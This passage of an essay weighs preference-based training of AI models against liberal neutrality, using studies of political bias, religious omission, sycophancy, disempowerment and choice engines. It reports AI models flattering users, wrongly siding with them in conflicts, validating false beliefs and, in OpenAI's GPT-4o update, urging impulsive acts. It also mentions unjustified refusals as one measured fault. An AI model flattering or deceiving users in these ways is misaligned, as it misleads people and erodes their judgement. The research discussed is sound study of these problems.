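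A Claude model did the grading. GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, while in a similar exercise with human graders agreement was 85%. But models may agree with each other only because they overlook the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

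OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without a good reason. The company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations aren't political.

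Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes another standard, used by researchers in Sweden: the positions of the parties in that autumn's election. The researchers compared these positions with about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 political issues, and found that most models were somewhere near the middle.

A company's models can seem neutral by one definition and not by another. Grok did very well on Anthropic's test, and both American sides liked it about equally, though not very much. In Sweden it was the only model to stand out, deviating on migration, crime and gender. GPT gave mostly neutral texts in Sweden but had the widest gap between the American sides. The studies used different model versions and covered different countries, which may explain some of these differences. Still, a company that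 calls its model neutral should say which test it means.

### Political camps and ways of life

All these tests are mainly about politics, whereas the liberal defence of preferences is about conceptions of the good. Two nuns may share a conception of the good but vote for different parties, and a nun and a banker may agree about the minimum wage but not about how to live.

Stray and colleagues divided people by whether they thought abortion should be legal, but the Christian girl wants to know whether to have one. Many people think abortion is wrong but should be legal, so an answer that balanced the two legal positions would not help her much. Such an answer could also please both political sides while assuming that what matters is her education and peace of mind. OpenAI's test comes closer to her question, since it includes questions such as "Are young moms happy?", but it sorts them on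 a scale from liberal to conservative.

Some research looks at how models treat ways of life. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) put 150 everyday questions to 27 models, on topics such as forgiveness and saving a marriage after an affair. The models mentioned religion less often than people would expect, judging by a survey of 1,125 Americans. They mentioned it more readily on death and the meaning of life than on grief, marriage or addiction, where many believers rely on it most. The researchers chose the 150 questions because they had the largest mismatches, so the study doesn't show how big the gap is in ordinary use. It also gave full marks for any mention of religion, even a suggestion to meditate, so a high score doesn't show that a model helps believers as well as it helps unbelievers.

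Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three models ten personal dilemmas from users in ten countries. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), the models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than people's answers to the World Values Survey. The gap was about 1.8 points for arranged marriage and close to zero for a choice between religion and career. For Japan, the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers. These figures are rough, since the study compared advice about arranged marriage with national attitudes to divorce. A model whose advice matched the survey wouldn't necessarily be neutral, because its advice to an Indian woman who wants to choose her own husband might reflect what most Indians think.

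*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) argues that models have an unacknowledged worldview, marked by therapeutic language and expressive individualism. If that is right, a chatbot could be fair to every political party and still treat self-expression as the purpose of life.

Parts of the tests for political neutrality would also work for ways of life. Researchers could ask people whether an answer describes their way of life fairly, and could pair requests from a nun and a surgeon as Anthropic pairs requests from Democrats and Republicans. Presenting both sides would work badly, however. Citizens have to live under one minimum wage, so each has a reason to hear the other side's case. But a widow who asks how to get through her first Christmas alone needs help that suits her, not one paragraph for believers and another for atheists.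 Neutrality requires that her help be as good as the help other people get.

### A study of neutrality about ways of life

A proper test would start with groups that differ in how they live rather than how they vote. Researchers might recruit 300 people from each of several groups, such as religious orders, observant Muslim families, ambitious secular professionals, full-time parents and people who live for a sport or an art. They would have to seek out the smaller groups. Participants would bring questions from their own lives, so that they judged help they wanted.

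The researchers would train three versions of the same base model, one on preferences, one on structured values and one on written principles. They would also test each version with some information about the user. Participants would rate answers without knowing which model produced them, judging whether each answer helped by their own standards and described their way of life fairly. People who know that way of life well would check the answers for mistakes, since participants may like an answer that is wrong about their own tradition.

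Everyone should also rate the same few answers on neutral subjects, such as how to mend a bicycle. If nuns give lower scores even on these answers, the researchers can adjust for it, so that no group gains by being hard to please.

Suppose that after this correction the preference-trained model scores 0.75 with the professionals and 0.55 with the nuns, while the model trained on structured values scores 0.72 and 0.66. The preference-trained model would be less neutral, even though its designers wrote no theory of the good into it. If the scores were reversed, defenders of preferences would have much better evidence than they have now. The researchers would still have chosen the groups, so they should publish the list in advance and let participants say that none of the groups describes them.

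## When people approve of answers that weaken their own judgement

People sometimes give high ratings to answers that flatter them or make their decisions for them. This is a problem for a developer that follows preferences out of respect for people's judgement. A user's rating expresses her judgement of the answer, but the answer may leave her worse at judging other things, such as whether she owes her sister an apology. The developer can give her the answers she likes, or it can discount those ratings and risk treating her as someone who doesn't know what is good for her.

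### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter people and agree with them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

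OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company thinks users' feedback probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because it can favour agreeable answers. It doesn't blame the buttons alone, since the update also changed other things, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations.

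Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company sided with the users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

OpenAI came to regret answers that users had approved of, which suggests that approval does not settle what a good answer is. A defender of preferences can reply that the company measured approval too soon. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives this reply some support, because the company admits there that it focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. Letting users choose a personality leaves the judgement to them, but to measure long-term satisfaction OpenAI must decide how long to wait and what to ask.

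### Being told you were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what flattery does to people in conflict with someone else. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of someone who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. A model answered that this seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

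The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict of their own and discuss it with an AI for eight rounds. One version of the AI affirmed what they had done, and the other disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again.

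In two more experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The reply affected their judgements about equally whether it was warm or neutral, and whether they thought a person or a machine had written it. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whom the AI had affirmed.

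These results show that an AI's verdict can influence people, but they don't show how much of the influence came from flattery. The experiments had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the gap may come from people who doubted themselves after the AI disapproved. When people discussed their own conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to repair a relationship as good, which it usually is, but a woman who has just left a controlling husband may be right not to apologise. All the participants were in the US, and the researchers measured what they intended to do, not what they did.

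The most troubling finding for a defender of preferences is that participants rated the flattering and unflattering versions as equally objective. Someone who asks whether she was wrong usually wants an impartial opinion. If she gets flattery and mistakes it for impartiality, she hasn't got what she wanted, even though she rates the answer highly.

Telling people that an AI flatters them may not protect their judgement. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compares three kinds of label with no label and, as the title indicates, finds that labels change what people think of the AI without weakening its effect on them. This counts against the idea that a company may lean towards one view as long as it says so plainly, because a label can make the influence less covert but leave it just as strong.

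Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. When people could choose among response styles, most chose the flattering one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. A liberal can respect that choice, since someone who has had a bad day may want company more than advice. But a developer who recorded the choice without the reason might take it as evidence of what good advice sounds like.

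The three-week study also found drawbacks that she might not have foreseen. By the end, people using the flattering AI were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people.

In the November user studies reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an ordinary AI about the same as two flattering ones for respect, satisfaction and trust. But they disliked an AI designed to be objective, giving it an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering version. A company may therefore gain little approval by adding flattery, but could lose some by removing whatever flattery its ordinary model already contains.

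### Handing over judgement

People also ask AI systems to judge and decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A single conversation seldom reveals what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these things to happen:

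- Reality distortion potential arises when the AI could lead a user to believe something false, for example by confirming her theory that the government is watching her.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user leaves moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking it to tell her whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion potential arises when a user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the AI, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as it wrote it.

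Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and the other two kinds were less common. But the researchers point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The rate including moderate cases was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% in those about software.

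The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, someone had acted against her own values, often by sending a message that the AI had drafted. Some of these people later said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think their figures are too low, because others presumably regretted a message without returning to say so.

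Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, to find out whether users approve of such conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having judged or acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief.

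Ratings can warn a developer about harm that users notice, such as an embarrassing message to an ex-boyfriend. But someone who has become convinced that her neighbours are spying on her has no reason to complain about a chatbot that agreed, so feedback may not correct this kind of harm.

However, training does not necessarily reproduce the pattern in thumbs-up ratings. The researchers also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, collected 32 answers to each and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers did not much change the share of selected answers that were disempowering. So this model would probably not make the problem worse, but it would not fix it either. The test is rough because the AI that graded the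 answers sometimes judged the same advice differently when it came with a phrase such as "but you know best".

Together with OpenAI's experience, this suggests that a lot depends on which preferences a developer uses. Anthropic's preference model scored answers on more than whether they pleased users, and OpenAI ran into trouble after it gave users' pleasure more weight. In both cases, the developer's own idea of a good answer probably had some influence on the outcome.

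### Do people want to defer?

The study measures potential for harm rather than harm itself. Sharma and colleagues point out that a visit to a doctor also has potential for disempowerment, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. The study is also observational, and users rated whole conversations, so nobody knows how they would have rated different answers. Perhaps people who ask for reassurance are more likely to give a thumbs up whatever the answer. The results may not apply to other companies' models.

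Sharma and colleagues offer another explanation, that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They don't regard deference as disempowering in itself, because children rightly rely on their parents and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under someone's authority, as a nun does when she takes a vow of obedience.

Their measure is not neutral about this, though. On their scale, an AI has no potential to distort value judgements if it helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives. They believe that people must discover their values for themselves, and they mention the psychotherapist Carl Rogers as having a similar approach. The Christian participant in the moral graph study believed she found hers in the Bible. If she asked a chatbot what scripture says about a quarrel with her sister and accepted the answer, the classifier might flag her for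 handing over her moral judgement. She would say she was consulting an authority she had accepted long ago.

It helps to separate flattery from deference, because respect asks for different things in the two cases.

Suppose a woman asks whether she was wrong to miss her brother's wedding, and the chatbot's honest assessment is that she was. Telling her so is not paternalistic, because she asked and remains free to disagree. But flattering her may be paternalistic. If the developer trains the chatbot to reassure her because it thinks people like her can't cope with criticism, the developer is making the kind of negative judgement about her capacities that Quong objects to. If she says that she only wants comfort tonight, the chatbot can comfort her without telling her that she was right.

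Suppose she asks the chatbot to write the apology for her. How she speaks to her brother is her decision, and a developer who refuses because she ought to find her own words substitutes its judgement for hers. The chatbot can write the message and then ask whether it sounds like her, a quick check that might have spared some of the people who regretted what they sent. If she wants a message that will frighten her brother into silence, the developer has a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with her good.

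### Approval today and approval next month

People often change their minds about an answer, so a developer could wait before asking what they think of it. Suppose 80% of users approve of a flattering answer about a quarrel when they first read it, while 60% approve of a candid one. A month later, after some of them have spoken to the other person, approval of the flattering answer has fallen to 50% and approval of the candid one has risen to 70%. Harsanyi would use the later figures, because by then people know more and have calmed down. A liberal can agree without taking a view on what a good life is, since these are still the users' own judgements of the answers.

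But waiting doesn't always help. If a chatbot has persuaded someone that her colleagues are plotting against her, she may be even more grateful for it after a month. Flattery could also change what people want from advice. If 90% of users approve after a year of flattering answers, they may have found that encouragement suits them, or lost their tolerance for criticism. The same problem arose with Voorhoeve's artist, who might become a banker and be glad that he had.

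A developer can learn more by randomly assigning people to a flattering or a candid version of its AI for a few months, then switching them to the other and asking which they want to keep. People who have used both can compare them. They may still favour whichever they used last, so half should start with each.

The developer could also ask people in advance, when they aren't upset. A settings page might include the question, "When you tell me about an argument, do you want to hear if I think you were in the wrong?" If a user answers yes, she has authorised the chatbot to tell her unwelcome things later, and the developer doesn't have to guess what she would want on reflection. She should be able to change the setting, even in the middle of a quarrel, although the chatbot could reasonably remind her why she chose it.

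### Sunstein's choice engines

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would let AI go further. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) defends "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose while leaving them free to choose differently. An engine would supply missing information and help people overcome biases, such as giving too little weight to the future. He wants to reduce "internalities", the harm people do to their future selves. Because an engine can adapt to each person, he thinks it can respect differences in what people care about.

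Sunstein warns that the companies running engines may be self-interested and could exploit people's biases, that engines might deceive or manipulate people, and that the law will have to guard against this. In *Brave New World?* (2025), he adds that engines may have biases of their own, including some that nobody can anticipate. He also suggests that engines might "nudge or require" people to take account of costs to others. That may be a good idea, but such an engine would serve other people's interests as well as the user's, and it ought to tell her so.

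The case for choice engines is easiest to accept when they correct people's means without changing their ends. Suppose a woman is choosing between two cars and plans to keep whichever she buys for six years. One is £2,000 cheaper to buy but costs £500 a year more in fuel. If she hasn't thought about fuel, the engine can show her that the car with the lower price will cost her £1,000 more in total. Almost nobody would object to this, and she may well be grateful.

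Suppose she knows all this and still wants the cheaper car, because a pound she spends over the next six years matters only 60% as much to her as a pound today. The extra fuel then counts as £1,800 to her, less than the £2,000 she saves now. An economist might call this a mistake, an example of present bias. She might reply that she has a baby and needs the money this year. The engine can't settle this with more arithmetic. Someone has to decide how much people should care about their future selves, and it is hard to tell whether that is a decision about means or about ends.

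In harder cases, an engine that treats overspending as a self-control problem might count a man's gifts to his church as overspending. An engine that uses evidence that most people regret quitting secure jobs might steer a woman away from a convent. She could ignore the advice, but the engine would have treated her deepest commitment as a probable error.

### McCord's reply

In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, the institute's Brendan McCord replies to Sunstein. The institute trains and funds people who build AI for human flourishing. Sunstein's engine steers people towards what they would choose if they had adequate information and no biases. McCord objects that the engine then defines what counts as a bias, and so sets the standard for judging people's choices. He expects people not to notice, because moving closer to the engine's definition of rationality will feel to them like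 becoming more rational.

Edelman and colleagues make essentially the same objection to repaired preferences, and both objections are strong in the convent case and fairly weak in the forgotten fuel case. A developer could respond by letting the engine correct only what the user would recognise as a mistake once she saw it, and by having it show her the correction instead of quietly rearranging her options.

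McCord's other objection would apply even to an engine that was always right. Sunstein draws on Mill and Hayek for the idea that choosers usually know their own situation best, and argues that AI can now sometimes know better. McCord answers that Mill also valued choosing because he thought people's mental and moral powers, like their muscles, improve only with use. Sunstein himself remarks that the words of *On Liberty* are about knowledge but "the music is romantic", and McCord accuses him of then ignoring this romantic side of Mill.

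On this argument, a woman who accepts the engine's choice of car may get a better car, but she hasn't practised weighing one thing against another. This hardly matters if it happens once, but if she defers to the engine on every important decision for ten years, McCord expects her judgement to decay. The worse her judgement gets, the more sense it makes for her to rely on the engine, which weakens her judgement further. McCord describes this as a gain in agency, the ability to get what one wants, and a loss of autonomy, which he defines as deciding by one's own judgement what to want. She can still opt out at any time, but she is less able to use that freedom well and less likely to notice if the engine starts to serve somebody else.

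McCord's evidence is suggestive but indirect. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who used ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems than those who practised without AI, but 17% worse in an exam without it. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. These results support McCord's worry about systems that do the work for people, but they also suggest that a system can help people without weakening them. It is also unclear whether judgement about one's own life fades in the same way as skill at school mathematics.

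Some skills may not be worth keeping. Sharma and colleagues observe that people who can no longer navigate by the stars are not disempowered if they have satellite navigation. Being good at buying cars may be another such skill, but being able to tell what matters to you in a marriage probably isn't, because you need that ability to check anyone else's answer.

The nun would reject both McCord's and Mill's views of freedom because she doesn't regard unused judgement as a loss. If a developer took McCord's argument as a design rule and withheld help so that users would exercise their judgement, the developer would be acting paternalistically for the sake of autonomy. McCord doesn't recommend this, but anyone who decides that people approve of too much help could easily be tempted to do it.

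Sunstein and McCord disagree partly about facts that researchers could check. A study could give one group a choice engine for a year, a second group an engine that lays out the considerations without recommending anything, and a third group no engine. Everyone would then make several new choices without help. If the first group chose as well as the others, as the participants themselves later judged it, McCord would have less reason to worry. If the first group chose worse but were still delighted with the engine, their approval would be poor evidence that it was good for them.

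### The rules developers write

AI companies have already taken positions on this in the documents they write for their models. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) sorts its instructions by who can override them. It prefers to put as many as it can at the lowest level, where users can set them aside without saying so, to "avoid being paternalistic". For example, the model normally avoids swearing, but a user who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate sets that rule aside. When OpenAI introduced that version, it said models should help users make their own best decisions, avoid steering them with an agenda and give critical feedback where appropriate.

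OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI's models follow a chain of command instead of pursuing humanity's benefit on their own, and gives respect for people's autonomy as a reason.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 has similar aims but relies more on the model's judgement of what is good for the user. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and also to care about their long-term well-being. The constitution treats flattery as harmful and paternalism as disrespectful. It accepts that people will rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, so Claude can give someone the code they ask for without teaching them how to write it.

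The two approaches will often lead to the same answer, but they start from different ideas. OpenAI's levels rest mainly on the user's authority, because they determine what she may change. Anthropic's test of reflection is closer to Harsanyi's informed preferences. Suppose a man asks a chatbot every evening to write his messages to his girlfriend. OpenAI's scheme most obviously has the model write them, while Anthropic's also requires it to consider whether he would be glad, on reflection, to have conducted his relationship this way. That could save him from something he would regret, but the model has to guess what he would think, and if it has little information about him, it has to use its makers' idea of a relationship.

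A rule against paternalism itself reflects a value that designers have chosen. Many people think a good teacher or friend should sometimes push them, and some religious traditions expect an elder to correct a novice whether or not she asks. To people with these views, an assistant that always leaves the decision to the user may seem more indifferent than respectful. A developer can still defend the rule as Patten defends neutrality, without claiming that the value behind it is neutral.

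Even designers who agree on such a rule have to decide what it requires. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well 25 models support human agency, defined as people's capacity to shape their own future. In one of its six sets of tests, a user cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money. A model does well if it accepts this and badly if it steers her towards the money. In another, a user asks the model to make an important life decision for her and explains why she wants it to. Here a model does well if it leaves the decision to her, even though she has said she would prefer not to make it.

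Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about what agency is, and that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at accepting unusual values. That test may matter most for the nun, because a model that steers people who care about palindromes towards money may also steer her towards a pension despite her vow.

People who reject a rule against paternalism lose less from it if they can turn it off. A novice who wants her assistant to scold her for missing prayers should be able to arrange that, and under OpenAI's scheme she can, unless something at a higher level forbids it. This freedom probably has limits. Sharma and colleagues say that when someone is in an acute crisis, her immediate safety should come before her empowerment, and most liberals would accept that exception.

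Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery when the company released the April 2025 update, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it is adding such tests, and the people who write them have to decide how much agreement is too much.
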